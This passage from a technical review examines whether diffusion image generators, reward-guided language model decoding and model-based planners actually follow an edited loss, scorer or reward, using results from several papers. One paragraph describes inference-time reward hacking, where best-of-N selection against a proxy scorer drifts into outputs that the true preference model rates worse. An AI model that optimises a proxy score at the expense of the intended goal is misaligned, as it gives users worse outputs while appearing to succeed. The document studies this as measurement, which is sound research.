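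The target position appears only in the loss, so the loss must have moved the endpoint. The size of the response also depended on the search method. With the same generator and loss, an earlier method, FreeDoM, reduced the distance term by 76%, to 34.95. Shen and colleagues' version, which adjusts the step size to the gradient, reduced it by 98%. The obstacle penalty rose from 0 to 1.15, presumably because some routes to the target pass near the obstacle.

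### What weight sweeps have found

In *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, Jiang and Ma (2026) varied the weight of classifier-free guidance in three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The table gives their results for the largest version, Stable Diffusion XL, with eight sampling steps.

| Weight | Caption match (CLIP) | Predicted preference (ImageReward) | Distance from real images (FID) | Diversity (Vendi) |
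|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.68 | −0.35 | 91 | 5.53 |
| 7 | 31.82 | 0.21 | 73 | 4.84 |
| 11 | 31.75 | 0.16 | 73 | 5.04 |
| 15 | 31.34 | −0.05 | 79 | 5.58 |
| 19 | 30.51 | −0.38 | 92 | 6.14 |
| 23 | 29.46 | −0.72 | 105 | 6.70 |

CLIP is a network trained to match images with text, and ImageReward is one trained to predict which image people will prefer. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and is lower when they match more closely. The Vendi score is roughly the number of distinct images among 16 generated from one caption.

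As the guidance weight rises from 3 to 7, the images match their captions better and vary less, as expected if guidance concentrates the samples on the caption. Above 11, caption match falls and diversity rises, even though the guidance toward the caption is stronger. Jiang and Ma attribute the extra diversity to distorted colors and broken shapes, which make the images differ without adding meaningful variety.

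Too few steps seem to cause much of this reversal. In a second experiment, Jiang and Ma held the weight at 23 and varied the number of steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Caption match rose from 26.79 with four steps to 30.64 with eight and 31.58 with 32. The last score is higher than any obtained with eight steps, whatever the weight. Diversity fell from 7.20 to 4.45. A large weight makes a sampler with too few steps overshoot, much as a large penalty made the gradient loop diverge in the earlier worked example. An experimenter who varied the weight only at eight steps might conclude that the generator stops following strong guidance, when it would follow it with more steps.

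Step counts may also explain a disagreement between two studies. *Guidance Matters* (2026) ran Stable Diffusion XL with 50 steps and found that ratings from ImageReward and several other scorers kept rising as the weight increased from 5.5 to 20. Jiang and Ma's ImageReward scores fell over much of that range. The studies also used different prompts, which could explain some or all of the disagreement.

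The scores in *Guidance Matters* can rise even as image quality declines. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", the score from HPS v2, a preference scorer, rose from 31.45 at a weight of 5.5 to 32.60 at 20, although the colors had become oversaturated and the quality had begun to decline. GenEval, a benchmark that checks for the requested objects, counts, colors and positions, showed a smaller and less regular gain. Its overall score was 55.8% at a weight of 5.5, 58.5% at 7.6, 59.6% at 14.1 and 56.5% at 16.1. With 553 prompts, differences of about two points could be due to chance.

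The timing of guidance can matter as much as its strength, so two systems with the same stated weight can be following quite different objectives. Jiang and Ma tried a schedule with the same average weight as constant guidance but concentrated at intermediate noise levels. At a nominal weight of 23 and eight steps, it raised the caption match of Stable Diffusion XL from 29.46 to 32.00 and its ImageReward score from −0.72 to 0.40. *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (2026) reports a sweep in which guidance acts only within a chosen interval of the process. Raising the weight from 7.5 to 12.5 changed FID from 24.0 to 25.6, while moving one end of the interval from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered it to 19.7.

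*Guidance Matters* describes how to measure the guidance weight a system actually applies. At each step, the experimenter takes the difference between the captioned and uncaptioned predictions and calculates how far the actual update moves in that direction. On one set of 100 prompts, Z-Sampling had a nominal weight of 5.5 but an effective weight of 13.5. HPS v2 rated its images above those of ordinary guidance for 90% of the prompts when ordinary guidance used a weight of 5.5, but for only 74% when it used 13.5. The paper also introduces a method designed to exploit the bias, and its win rate fell from 62% to 48% once the weights matched. Any comparison of two guiding methods needs to match their effective weights too, because a larger movement in the old direction can be mistaken for a response to a new objective.

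### Why the samples do not follow the tilted distribution

The formula given earlier for the guidance weight describes a tilted distribution, which on this scale is

$$p_w(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)^{w}\,p(x)^{1-w},$$

where $c$ is the caption. If guided images really followed it, the experimenter could calculate the expected response to any weight. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, showed that they do not, even when the network makes no errors.

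Classifier-free guidance doesn't sample correctly from the tilted distribution because it tilts the noisy distributions with and without the caption. A correct sampler would tilt the distribution of clean images first, then work backward from noisy versions of the result. The two procedures agree at the end, when no noise is left, but by then the earlier steps have moved the samples away from where a correct sampler would have taken them.

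Bradley and Nakkiran work out a case in which each "image" is a single number. Without a caption the numbers have a variance of 2, and with the caption they have a variance of 1, both around a mean of zero. The variance after guidance is then

| Weight | Tilted distribution, $\frac{2}{w+1}$ | DDPM, $\frac{2-2^{2-2w}}{2w-1}$ | DDIM, $2^{1-w}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
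| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

At a weight of 3, an exact sampler of the tilted distribution would reduce the variance by 0.50, while DDIM reduces it by 0.75, so the response ratio is 150% even though both the network and the loop work perfectly. The mismatch can also be in position or shape rather than scale. In a second example with two well-separated clusters, tilting leaves the captioned cluster almost unchanged, but both samplers shift its center and DDIM also makes it lopsided.

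Bradley and Nakkiran also proved that, in the limit of very small steps, each step of the DDPM version is equivalent to an ordinary DDIM step for the caption followed by one step of Langevin dynamics toward a tilted distribution with weight $2w - 1$. Guidance therefore pushes the samples toward a tilted distribution, but it takes only one Langevin step before the noise level and the target change. Extra Langevin steps at each noise level would bring the samples closer to the target. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) describes samplers that take these extra steps. It also presents its own approach, which first draws an image with little or no guidance, then repeatedly adds noise and removes it with guidance.

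For DDIM, Jiang and Ma derived the exact distribution. It is the tilted one multiplied by a correction:

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,w(w-1)\int g(s)^2\,\lVert d_s \rVert^2\,ds\right)$$

The integral runs along the image's path through the noise levels. The function $g(s)$ sets the rate at which noise enters at level $s$, and $d_s$ is the difference between the gradients of log-probability with and without the caption. The correction equals 1 when $w$ is 0 or 1. When $w$ is greater than 1, the correction makes an image rarer if its path crosses regions where the caption changes the prediction a lot.

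Jiang and Ma checked their formula on ten points spaced around a circle, where the "caption" makes four neighboring points twice as likely as the rest. Tilting with a weight of 9 should make those four equally common, and each of them $2^9 = 512$ times as common as each of the others. In 200,000 samples drawn with exact gradients, the rarest of the four turned up only 10% as often as the most common, and the two points at the ends of the group had nearly vanished. The formula predicted the observed shares to within about 2 percentage points in total.

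To find the expected response for a guided generator, an experimenter should run the same sampler with exact predictions on a small problem, or use the exact formula where it applies. If the experimenter compared the outputs with the simple tilted distribution instead, a faithful loop would appear to overshoot or to lose some of the outputs that the objective favors.

Training-free guidance also departs from its target because it averages the possible clean images before computing the loss. The exact guidance depends on $\log \mathbb{E}[\exp(-\ell)]$, which averages $\exp(-\ell)$ over all the clean images that the noisy one could become. If a noisy picture could become either a red van or a blue one, the method computes the loss on a purplish van, which the generator would never produce.

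### When the guiding loss falls but the feature does not appear

Shen and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to guide a generator toward the class "indigo bird". They recorded the classifier's loss at every step and compared it with the loss on 100 real photographs of indigo birds. In a successful run, the loss fell quickly near the end. The loss also reached a low level in a run that failed to produce the bird, so that run would count as following its objective if judged by the loss alone.

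They attribute the failure to *adversarial gradients*. Tiny pixel changes that mean nothing to a person can change an image classifier's answer, and the classifier's gradient often points toward such changes. To show this, they started from a random background and followed a classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps without a generator. A classifier trained on noisy images produced something that resembled the target bird. The off-the-shelf ResNet-50 produced no recognizable shape, because its gradient lowered the loss without making the image look more like the bird.

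Noise helps because it smooths the loss. Shen and colleagues prove that if a loss never exceeds $C$ in size, averaging it over noise of size $\sigma$ limits its change to at most $C\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ per unit of distance, even if the original loss jumps abruptly between neighboring images. Small pixel changes can therefore lower the loss less. A classifier trained on noisy images gets this smoothing from its training. For off-the-shelf networks, Shen and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over ten shifted, resized, recolored or partly blanked copies of the estimated image, which brought back some of the target's color and shape.

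*Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) includes an experiment that shows how much of a measured response can be of this kind. The generators could already generate 30 kinds of bird, and the guidance was meant to select one of 143 species within those kinds. One classifier guided the images and a different one graded them. Each species was the target equally often. A generator whose output did not depend on the target species could therefore match it in at most 30 out of 143 images, or 21%, because the species shares within each kind cannot add up to more than 100%.

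A generator called DiT matched the target species in 26.6% of images under light guidance and 29.6% under stronger guidance, so the guidance had a real but small effect. But with the stronger guidance, the FID between DiT's images and the general set of real photographs more than doubled, from 6.7 to 14.2, and many of the images repeated the same poses and dark backgrounds. The FID against real photographs of the *target species* fell only from 38.1 to 36.7. It should have fallen clearly if stronger guidance had been making the birds more like the species.

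Another generator, JiT-H, matched the target equally often under moderate guidance but came closer to real photographs of the species, with an FID of 32.9. Lee and Lee attribute the difference to what each network predicts. DiT predicts the noise, so the sampler must calculate the clean image from that prediction. When the picture is 10% image and 90% noise, this calculation multiplies the network's error by nine. JiT-H avoids the multiplication by predicting the clean image directly. With small networks that differed only in this respect, 93.3% of the guided samples from the clean-data predictor stayed close to the data, compared with 0.5% for the noise predictor. DiT and JiT-H also differ in size and design, so the bird results are weaker evidence for this explanation.

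In the experiment on artistic style, the guiding loss measured how far an image's textures were from those of a painting, while a separate classifier checked whether the image still showed its original subject. As the guidance weight on DiT rose from 0 to 10, the style distance fell to 5.30, but the share of recognizable subjects also fell, from 89% to 1.5%. At a weight of 10, JiT-H reached a style distance of 5.48 and kept 80% of its subjects recognizable. An experimenter who recorded only the style distance would rank DiT as the more responsive system.

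This is why the protocol includes an independent measure, but a second network may not be independent enough. Shen and colleagues guided one generator with a small CLIP model and graded its images with a larger one. This catches images that fool only the small model, but it may miss images that fool CLIP models in general. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) uses the guiding classifier to measure accuracy as well, which would count adversarial images as successes. The paper therefore also measures how far the generated images are from real images of the target class.

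Preference scorers are a risky choice for either guidance or evaluation. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) notes that developers now use them for both, as well as for training, and finds that they favor attractive faces even when the picture has visible flaws. Asking for an "attractive" face instead of an "unattractive" one can be enough to make the old Stable Diffusion 1.5 score higher than the much stronger GPT-Image-2. If the scorers used for guidance and evaluation share such a bias, the evaluation will miss the mistakes it causes. For an edit like "make the van red", human raters or a simple measurement of the van's color would be safer.

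### Changing the scorer or the weight for text

For text, the simplest guided system draws several complete responses from a fixed language model and returns the one with the highest score. Swapping the scorer changes the selection step but not the model or the candidates, so any difference in output must come from the new scores. The best-of-$N$ bound derived earlier limits how much the output can change.

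Outputs can fully follow a new scorer and still be bad. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tests for this by selecting responses with one scorer and judging them with another, the "gold" model whose preferences trained the first. In a simpler simulation, the two scores agree up to a threshold, above which the true score falls as the selecting score rises. Suppose 5% of responses lie above the threshold. The highest-scoring response is then above it 19% of the time with 4 candidates, 56% with 16, and 96% with 64. Adding candidates raises the selecting score, but also makes the selected response more likely to come from the region where that score is wrong.

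*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* varies a scorer's accuracy while keeping the model fixed. The model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answers multiple-choice questions about images. Without a scorer, it is right 63.4% of the time when it samples an answer and 66.1% when it gives its most likely one. The experimenters added an artificial scorer that rewards the correct answer at a chosen rate and otherwise rewards a wrong one. Because each question has only a few possible answers, they could calculate the tilted probabilities exactly. This guarantees that the outputs follow the objective, so the experiment tests how useful a faulty objective is.

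Suppose a model answering a two-choice question gives the correct answer a 63% chance, and the scorer's weight is 2. The chance rises to 93% if the scorer rewards the correct answer and falls to 19% if it rewards the wrong one. With a scorer that is right 60% of the time, the average chance of a correct answer is still 63%, so the edit changes many individual answers without improving overall accuracy, and measuring accuracy alone would not reveal those changes.

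The experimental results are consistent with this. When the weight could not be negative, accuracy fell smoothly toward the level without a scorer as the scorer became less reliable. When the scorer was right less than 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing on these questions, a negative weight improved accuracy because the scorer's choice of an answer was then evidence that the answer was wrong.

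*The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) points out that the earlier distinction between finding the best output and sampling matters for text too. A search for the highest reward can return strange text that the model would almost never write. A sampler that must also stay close to the model's own distribution rarely produces such text unless the text's reward is large enough to outweigh its low probability.

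*Reward-guided decoding* applies the score while the model is still writing. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the usual rule for choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) $y_t$ after a prompt $x$ and the text so far:

$$p_w(y_t) \propto p(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\,\exp\bigl(w\,r(x, y_{1:t})\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the fixed model and $r$ scores the text including the new token. If the system always takes the top-scoring token, an experimenter can predict the exact weight $w$ at which the output should switch. For example, if the model gives "bridge" a probability of 60% and "tunnel" 30%, and the scorer rates "tunnel" one point higher, the output should change from "bridge" to "tunnel" when $w$ passes $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. This predictability means the small-step test described earlier would work well.

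*SyRuP* (2026), a method for making language models follow their standing instructions, has two weights. One multiplies a trained reward. The other multiplies the change in the model's own predictions when it receives the real instructions instead of neutral ones, similar to classifier-free guidance. Only the first weight brings in an outside score, so only a response to changing that weight is evidence that the loop follows something other than the language model. With both weights at zero, the system returns the model's ordinary output, which serves as a baseline. SyRuP also limits the choice to the model's $k$ most likely tokens, so changing the weights cannot make it choose a token outside that list.

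Scoring one token at a time creates a gap much like the one in image guidance, because tilting each step is not the same as tilting the whole response. Suppose a model begins half its replies with "Yes" and half with "Sorry", and 90% of the "Yes" replies are helpful but only 10% of the "Sorry" replies are. A scorer gives 1 point to a helpful reply once it is complete, and the weight is 2. Tilting whole replies would raise the helpful share from 50% to 88%, mostly by making "Yes" more common. The token-by-token rule has no reward to apply at the first word, so it still writes "Sorry" half the time and can only improve what follows. The helpful share reaches 72%, so the response ratio is 57% even though the loop applies its rule perfectly.

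A scorer that estimates how each partial reply is likely to end would narrow this gap, and so would a search that compares several continuations. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes both kinds of system. To find out how much of a weak response comes from the token-by-token rule, an experimenter can apply the earlier reweighting method to complete replies from the unguided model and compare the result with the guided output.

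## What happens when a planner's cost or reward is changed?

A planner that searches with a learned world model can follow a cost it wasn't trained on, even its usual cost with the sign reversed. It responds less to the change when a network proposes the plans. It may not respond at all when it relies on a value function (a learned estimate of future reward) that still reflects the old objective.

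### How a planner uses its cost

Most of these planners use *model predictive control*. Janner (2023), in *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, describes the idea in two parts: fit a model that predicts the future from the past, then use it to choose among candidate sequences of actions. While it runs, the planner repeats this loop:

1. Propose a number of action sequences.
2. Predict the outcome of each one with the world model.
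3. Score the predicted outcomes with the cost or reward.
4. Carry out the first action of the best sequence.
5. Observe the new situation and start again.

Editing the cost directly changes only step 3. If the networks that propose and predict receive no description of the cost, any change in behavior must come from the changed scores. The edit takes effect the next time the planner runs, without further training.

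The planner optimizes over a limited number of future steps, called its horizon. Even if each short plan is optimal, the complete path they produce can differ from the best one. An experimenter should therefore compare each decision with the best plan over the same horizon, and judge the complete path separately.

### Reversing the sign of the cost

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, made a planner flee by reversing the cost that normally draws it to a goal. The planner, PLDM, moves a dot through two rooms joined by a door, in an image 64 pixels wide. An encoder $h$ turns each image into a list of numbers, and a predictor $f$ estimates how an action will change those numbers. The training data were 3 million recorded steps without any rewards. For a goal image $s_g$, the planner minimizes

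$$\text{Cost} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert h(s_g) - f(\hat z_t, a_t) \rVert,$$

where $\hat z_t$ is the predicted state after $t$ actions. This adds up the distance to the goal over the next $H = 16$ steps. The planner samples 500 action sequences and replans after every step.

Sobal and colleagues compared PLDM with HILP, a method that trains a policy. HILP learns to encode states so that the distance between two encodings reflects the number of steps from one state to the other. Its policy network then learns to move in any requested direction through the encoded space. To reach a goal, the policy receives the goal's direction as input.

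On the ordinary task, HILP reached 100% of goals in the other room, while PLDM reached 79.6%. Sobal and colleagues then tested the same trained networks with a second dot that chased the first along the shortest path. They gave both systems the chaser's position in place of a goal. For PLDM, they reversed the sign of the cost, so the planner looked for actions that maximized the distance. For HILP, they reversed the requested direction. An agent succeeded if it stayed at least 1.4 pixels from the chaser for 100 steps. The experimenters varied the chaser's speed and used an agent that never moved and one that moved at random as baselines.

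PLDM evaded the chaser better than HILP did and was farther from it at the end. With the original cost, PLDM would have moved toward the chaser as its goal. Its networks received no signal that the task had changed, so reversing the sign of the cost must have caused the evasion. HILP's trained policy network instead received a reversed direction as a new input. Its result shows how well the policy handles that input, not how well a planner follows its cost.

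The change in ranking is weaker evidence, because PLDM may do better at fleeing for other reasons. The dot can move at most 39 pixels in 16 steps, so many goals in the other room lie beyond the planner's horizon, while escaping a chaser usually takes only short moves. HILP's distances are designed to cover long routes, which helps with distant goals but matters less in a chase. Comparing the two systems on nearby goals would show how much of the change in ranking comes from the shorter distances.

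Successful evasion also doesn't measure how closely PLDM optimized the reversed cost. The cost uses the chaser's current position for all 16 predicted steps, so the planner acts as if the chaser stood still. An exact optimizer of this cost could run into a corner and get caught. To calculate a response ratio, an experimenter could save some situations from the chase, search many more than 500 sequences with the same world model, and compare the results with PLDM's choices.

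Sobal and colleagues also changed which moves were possible, a test the protocol recommends pairing with a change in cost. They trained new versions of the systems on small mazes and tested them on mazes with different walls. On a single fixed maze, every method reached at least 97% of goals. On unfamiliar mazes, PLDM did best and generalized from as few as five training layouts, while the other methods failed. The input images showed the new walls to all the systems, so the policies had the information but did not use it well.

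Planning takes much longer than running a policy. A 200-step episode took 13.4 seconds with PLDM, compared with 0.12 seconds for a policy with the same architecture as HILP's.

### New rewards with old proposals

PLDM's candidate plans are random variations, which contain little information about any particular task. In *Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) instead propose action sequences with a diffusion model trained to imitate recorded behavior. A second diffusion model predicts where those sequences lead. At each step, their planner, D-MPC, draws $N$ proposals, scores them, and carries out the first action of the best one.

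The usual score is $J$, a learned estimate of the total future reward. To give the planner a new task, Zhou and colleagues replace the score with

$$\kappa J + \tilde\kappa \tilde J,$$

where $\tilde J$ is the average of a new reward over the predicted steps, and $\kappa$ and $\tilde\kappa$ weight the old and new objectives. In their experiments on a simulated two-legged robot, they set $\kappa = 0$ and $\tilde\kappa = 1$, which removed the old score completely. The new reward depended only on the robot's height $h$:

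$$5\exp\left(-\frac{(h - h_{\text{target}})^2}{0.001}\right)$$

The robot lunged forward with its head down when the target height was 0.9, balanced when it was 1.2, and jumped repeatedly when it was 1.4. According to Zhou and colleagues, none of these behaviors appeared in the training data. They show one example of each and give no success rates, so the results show that the planner can respond to a changed target, but not how reliably.

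Zhou and colleagues conclude that the original reward had no influence on these behaviors. It did not affect the score, but the proposals still came from a network that had imitated a robot learning to walk. The robot lunged forward even though the new objective does not reward forward movement. This could be left over from the old task, but a robot that leans low may also move forward to avoid falling. An experimenter could check by adding a penalty for forward speed.

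Like EnerGNN's solver, the loop follows the edit by construction, because it always picks the proposal with the best new score. But the proposals may not include anything suitable, and this reward is so narrow that it makes the problem worse. A height within 0.02 of the target earns at least 3.4 of the 5 possible points, but an error of 0.05 earns only 0.4 and an error of 0.1 earns almost none. If every proposal is far from the target height, they all score about zero and the planner has almost no basis for choosing among them.

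Replanning can take the robot further than any single set of proposals would. Suppose a jump takes three decisions, and 5% of the proposals at each decision lead toward it. Without selection, the robot would make all three suitable choices about once in 8,000 attempts. With 64 proposals per decision, at least one is suitable 96% of the time, so the robot could complete the jump in 89% of attempts if the score favors the right partial movement at every stage. Replanning doesn't help if suitable proposals never occur. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the proposals may be poor for a task very different from the training data, and that the planner may then need more search.

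An experimenter can test whether the proposed plans limit the planner's response to a changed reward by adding random action sequences to the candidates while keeping that reward and the world model fixed. If the predicted score rises substantially, the network that proposes plans had been leaving out better ones. The improvement should also appear in the real environment, because the search may only have found unusual actions that the world model wrongly scores well.

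Zhou and colleagues found a related limit in an experiment with a damaged robot. When they restricted the force of one foot joint, D-MPC's score fell from 76 to 23. They then fine-tuned the world model on 100 episodes with the damaged joint, leaving the proposals and $J$ unchanged, but the score rose only to 31. The old proposals may be part of the reason, since they imitate a robot whose foot worked normally.

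### Guiding a whole plan toward a new reward

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, combine the proposal network and the world model in one diffusion model, Diffuser. It generates all the states and actions of a plan together by removing noise from them. If $p(\tau)$ is the probability of a plan $\tau$ under the trained network, the edited planner is meant to sample from

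$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,h(\tau),$$

where $h(\tau)$ is large for plans that earn a high reward or reach a goal. This is the tilted distribution from the earlier sections, applied to plans. At each denoising step, the gradient of the reward shifts the plan, much as a classifier's gradient shifts an image. The new reward enters only through $h$.

Janner and colleagues used one trained Diffuser for three block-stacking tasks and changed only $h$. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for perfect performance. With no guidance, Diffuser scored 58.7 at building a tower in any order. With guidance, it scored 45.6 at stacking the blocks in a specified order and 58.9 at matching a given arrangement. CQL, a method that learns a policy, scored 24.4 on the first task and 0 on the other two, even though the version for those two received the goal as an input.

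Chance would not explain the guided results. Four blocks can form a tower in 24 orders, so a planner that ignored the requested order would get a complete tower right only about 4% of the time. The comparison with CQL is harder to interpret because Diffuser was already much better at the task without a specified order.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the destination in a maze by fixing the last state of the plan. Diffuser's average score rose from 120 when the destination stayed the same to 129 when it varied. The score of IQL, another policy-learning method, fell from 47 to 17. However, Diffuser had trained on journeys between random places, so its training already included varied destinations.

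*Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (Jeon, Min and Park, 2025) tests less familiar rewards. In one task, the planner has to pick up gold that lies off the shortest route through a maze. In another, a robot arm has to place blocks where the reward is highest. The reward has a broad peak and a higher but narrower one, so an arm that follows the gradient can easily end up at the lower one.

The planner first generates several varied plans, using a term that pushes them apart. It then picks a random point in each plan, adds noise to the part after that point, and removes the noise, guided by the new reward. Finally, it chooses the plan with the best score. The table compares this method with simpler ones, none of which had further training for these tasks.

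| Search method | Gold, fixed destination | Gold, varied destination | Placement with two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser with gradient guidance | 6.8 | 8.8 | 31.1 |
| Many guided plans, keep the best | 21.1 | 44.9 | 35.7 |
| Tree-guided, without the second stage | 24.7 | 47.2 | 35.5 |
| Tree-guided, without the spreading term | 40.1 | 70.4 | 66.6 |
| Tree-guided, complete | 43.7 | 72.4 | 66.8 |

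The new reward had a much larger effect with a better search, as the summed energy did in the eight-queens puzzle. Most of the gain came from revising parts of the plans, and the term that pushed the plans apart added little.

The written reward in the gold task also had a problem, because it measured distance to the gold in two different ways. The gradient came from the *sum* of the distances between the gold and every point on the path, which favors staying near the gold throughout. The final choice among plans used the distance at the closest point, which better matches the instruction to pick up the gold once. An experimenter would have to reproduce both rules to predict the response.

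Jeon and colleagues also found that the best guidance weight for a gold task depended on how far the gold was from the planner's usual route. A single weight could therefore make the same planner look responsive in one maze and unresponsive in another. They argue that D-MPC would struggle with long tasks of this kind, but did not include it among their baselines.

One way to speed up Diffuser could hide its response to a changed reward. Janner and colleagues made each new plan by adding a little noise to the previous plan and then removing the noise, instead of starting from pure noise. On a walking task, performance hardly fell when they used a tenth of the usual number of denoising steps. After the reward changes, the previous plan still reflects the old reward, so the experimenter should clear it like any other saved starting point.

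### When a value function still reflects the old reward

Many planners predict only a few steps in detail and use a value function for everything after that. Zhou and colleagues define the score of a plan with $F$ steps as the expected value of

$$\sum_{k=0}^{F-1} \gamma^k R(s_k, a_k) + \gamma^F V(s_F),$$

where $R$ is the reward at each step, $V$ is the estimated reward after the last step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An experimenter who edits $R$ but leaves $V$ alone has changed only the part of the score that covers the next $F$ steps.

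Suppose a robot earned 1 point for every step it spent running, and the edit changes this to 1 point for every step it stands still. The planner looks 5 steps ahead, and $V$ covers the next 20, without discounting. Under the old reward, a robot that ended the plan running could earn 20 more points, while one that ended it standing could earn only 12, because it would need 8 steps to get up to speed.

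| Plan | New reward over 5 steps | Old value afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Stand still | 5 | 12 | 17 |

The robot keeps running, even though the loop used the new reward and compared the totals correctly. If it also takes 8 steps to stop, the correct values under the new reward are 12 for running and 20 for standing. The totals would then be 12 and 25, so the best plan is to stand still.

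The point at which the robot changes its behavior can reveal the old value function. If the experimenter multiplies the new reward by $w$, standing scores $5w + 12$ and running scores 20, so the robot stops only when $w$ passes 1.6. With correct values, it would stop at any positive weight. Lengthening the horizon has a similar effect to raising $w$, and with the old values unchanged, the robot would stop once the planner looked 9 steps ahead.

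Whether this counts as a failure to follow the stated objective depends on what that objective includes. If it includes the value function $V$, the planner found the best plan, and the edit did not change which plan was best. If it is only the written reward, the planner followed an objective learned in training. Experimenters should say which definition they use and test the edit with and without $V$.

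When Zhou and colleagues set $\kappa = 0$, they removed the old value function along with the old reward, because $J$ contains both. Without a value function, the planner accounts only for rewards within its horizon. That works for a reward such as height, which the robot can earn within a few steps, but the planner may not respond at all to a reward beyond its horizon. Retraining $V$ for the new reward would solve this, but it would also change trained weights, so any response could then come from the new training.

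Other parts of an agent can also store an old reward. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) describes an agent based on DreamerV3, a system that trains a policy inside its own world model. As conditions change, the agent updates its model of how the world moves but keeps its reward predictor frozen. This is useful for a robot that cannot measure its reward in a new environment. But because the agent trains only on predicted reward, changing the reward in the environment would not change what it learns to do.

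### When the agent has to discover the new reward

The LoCA ("local change adaptation") experiments study a similar problem in agents that learn about a new reward from experience. In the 2020 version by van Seijen and colleagues, described earlier, the reward at one end falls from 4 to 1 at the start of phase 2, while the other end stays at 2 throughout. The agent trains everywhere in phase 1, only near the changed end in phase 2, and everywhere again in phase 3.

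MuZero needed substantial further training in phase 3 before it headed for the better end. Van Seijen and colleagues also doubled its search from 50 to 100 simulations per decision, which made little difference. The agent needs 80 to 120 steps to reach an end in this task, so most of its searches probably stopped well short of one and relied on stored values, which more search of the same kind would not correct.

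Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the measurement in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They test the agent from starting points throughout the environment in all three phases, and count a method as adaptive if it gets close to the highest possible reward in both phase 1 and phase 2. The amount of extra training in phase 3 no longer matters, because even methods that don't plan can improve once they see the whole environment again.

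They first compared three simple planners in a grid. All three learned equally well in phase 1, but only one adapted in phase 2. It predicted one step at a time and updated the values of randomly chosen states, so the effect of the lower reward could spread across the grid. Another updated only the value of its current state, so values far from the change stayed the same. The third predicted two steps at a time, which tied its predictions to the agent's old behavior, as in the earlier grid experiment.

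Both unsuccessful planners earned less in phase 2 than Sarsa, a method with no world model. Sarsa did not respond to the change. It kept going to the old end and collected 1 point there, while the planners mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. Someone who compared only the rewards might have wrongly concluded that Sarsa had responded better.

Wan and colleagues then tested two larger systems, PlaNet and DreamerV2, on a simulated arm with two targets, and neither adapted. Both train on a replay buffer, a stored collection of past experience. When the buffer kept experience from phase 1, the old rewards interfered with the new ones. When the experimenters cleared the buffer, DreamerV2 learned the new reward but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

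*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) presents a way around this dilemma. Whenever the agent visits a place often enough, the buffer deletes the oldest experience from that area and keeps the rest. With this change, PlaNet and DreamerV2 both adapted. DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at the changed target. With an ordinary large buffer, it predicted about 2.5 there. The other target offered only 2, so going to the changed target was still the best choice under that prediction.

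The successful tests were fairly easy, since the arm could reach a target in about 25 actions. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues note that longer tasks might also require better planning.

LoCA differs from a direct edit because the agent has to learn the new reward, and nobody tells it that anything has changed. A failure can come from learning the reward, from planning with it, or from both. Writing the new reward into a planner with frozen weights would remove some of these causes but not others:

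| Cause of failure in LoCA | Would it remain after a direct edit? |
|---|---|
| The value function is out of date in places the agent has not revisited | Yes, if the planner uses that value function |
| The world model's predictions assume the old behavior | Yes |
| Old experience distorts the learned reward | No, the written reward replaces it |
| New training erases what the agent knew about other places | No, there is no new training |

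A system can therefore fail LoCA and still follow a direct edit. Another system might pass LoCA because it adapts well through learning, but have no written reward to edit.

Two newer papers also rely on learning. Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train a network that adjusts a frozen world model after seconds of new experience. They tested it on changes in the robot's body, its physics and its reward, and it adapted better than ordinary fine-tuning. But the adjustments work like new weights, so the system's response to a new reward would not show the effect of the reward alone. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that an agent needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to a change in the dynamics of a physical model car, and leaves changes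 in the reward to future work.

The survey *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes PT-DQN, a method that could help when a value function is out of date. It splits each value into a slow-changing part and a fast-changing correction, then adds them to choose an action. PT-DQN can adapt to changing rewards without a signal marking each change. But if someone edited the reward directly with all learning switched off, both parts would still hold values for the old reward.

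An experimenter could turn LoCA into a direct test by skipping phase 2. After phase 1, they would freeze every weight, write the new rewards of 1 and 2 into the planner, and start the agent in the middle. PlaNet is a good candidate because it searches at decision time and has no value function, although the experimenter would have to express the reward in terms of the world model's predictions. If PlaNet's horizon reaches both ends, it should go straight to the end worth 2. A planner with a shorter horizon that relies on its old value function would probably head for the other end, which that function still values at 4.

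## When does the test give the wrong answer?

The test can give a false positive, because a network may follow an edit to the objective without any explicit loop. It can also give a false negative, because a working loop may return almost the same output after the edit as before.

### A guidance weight that the network receives as an input

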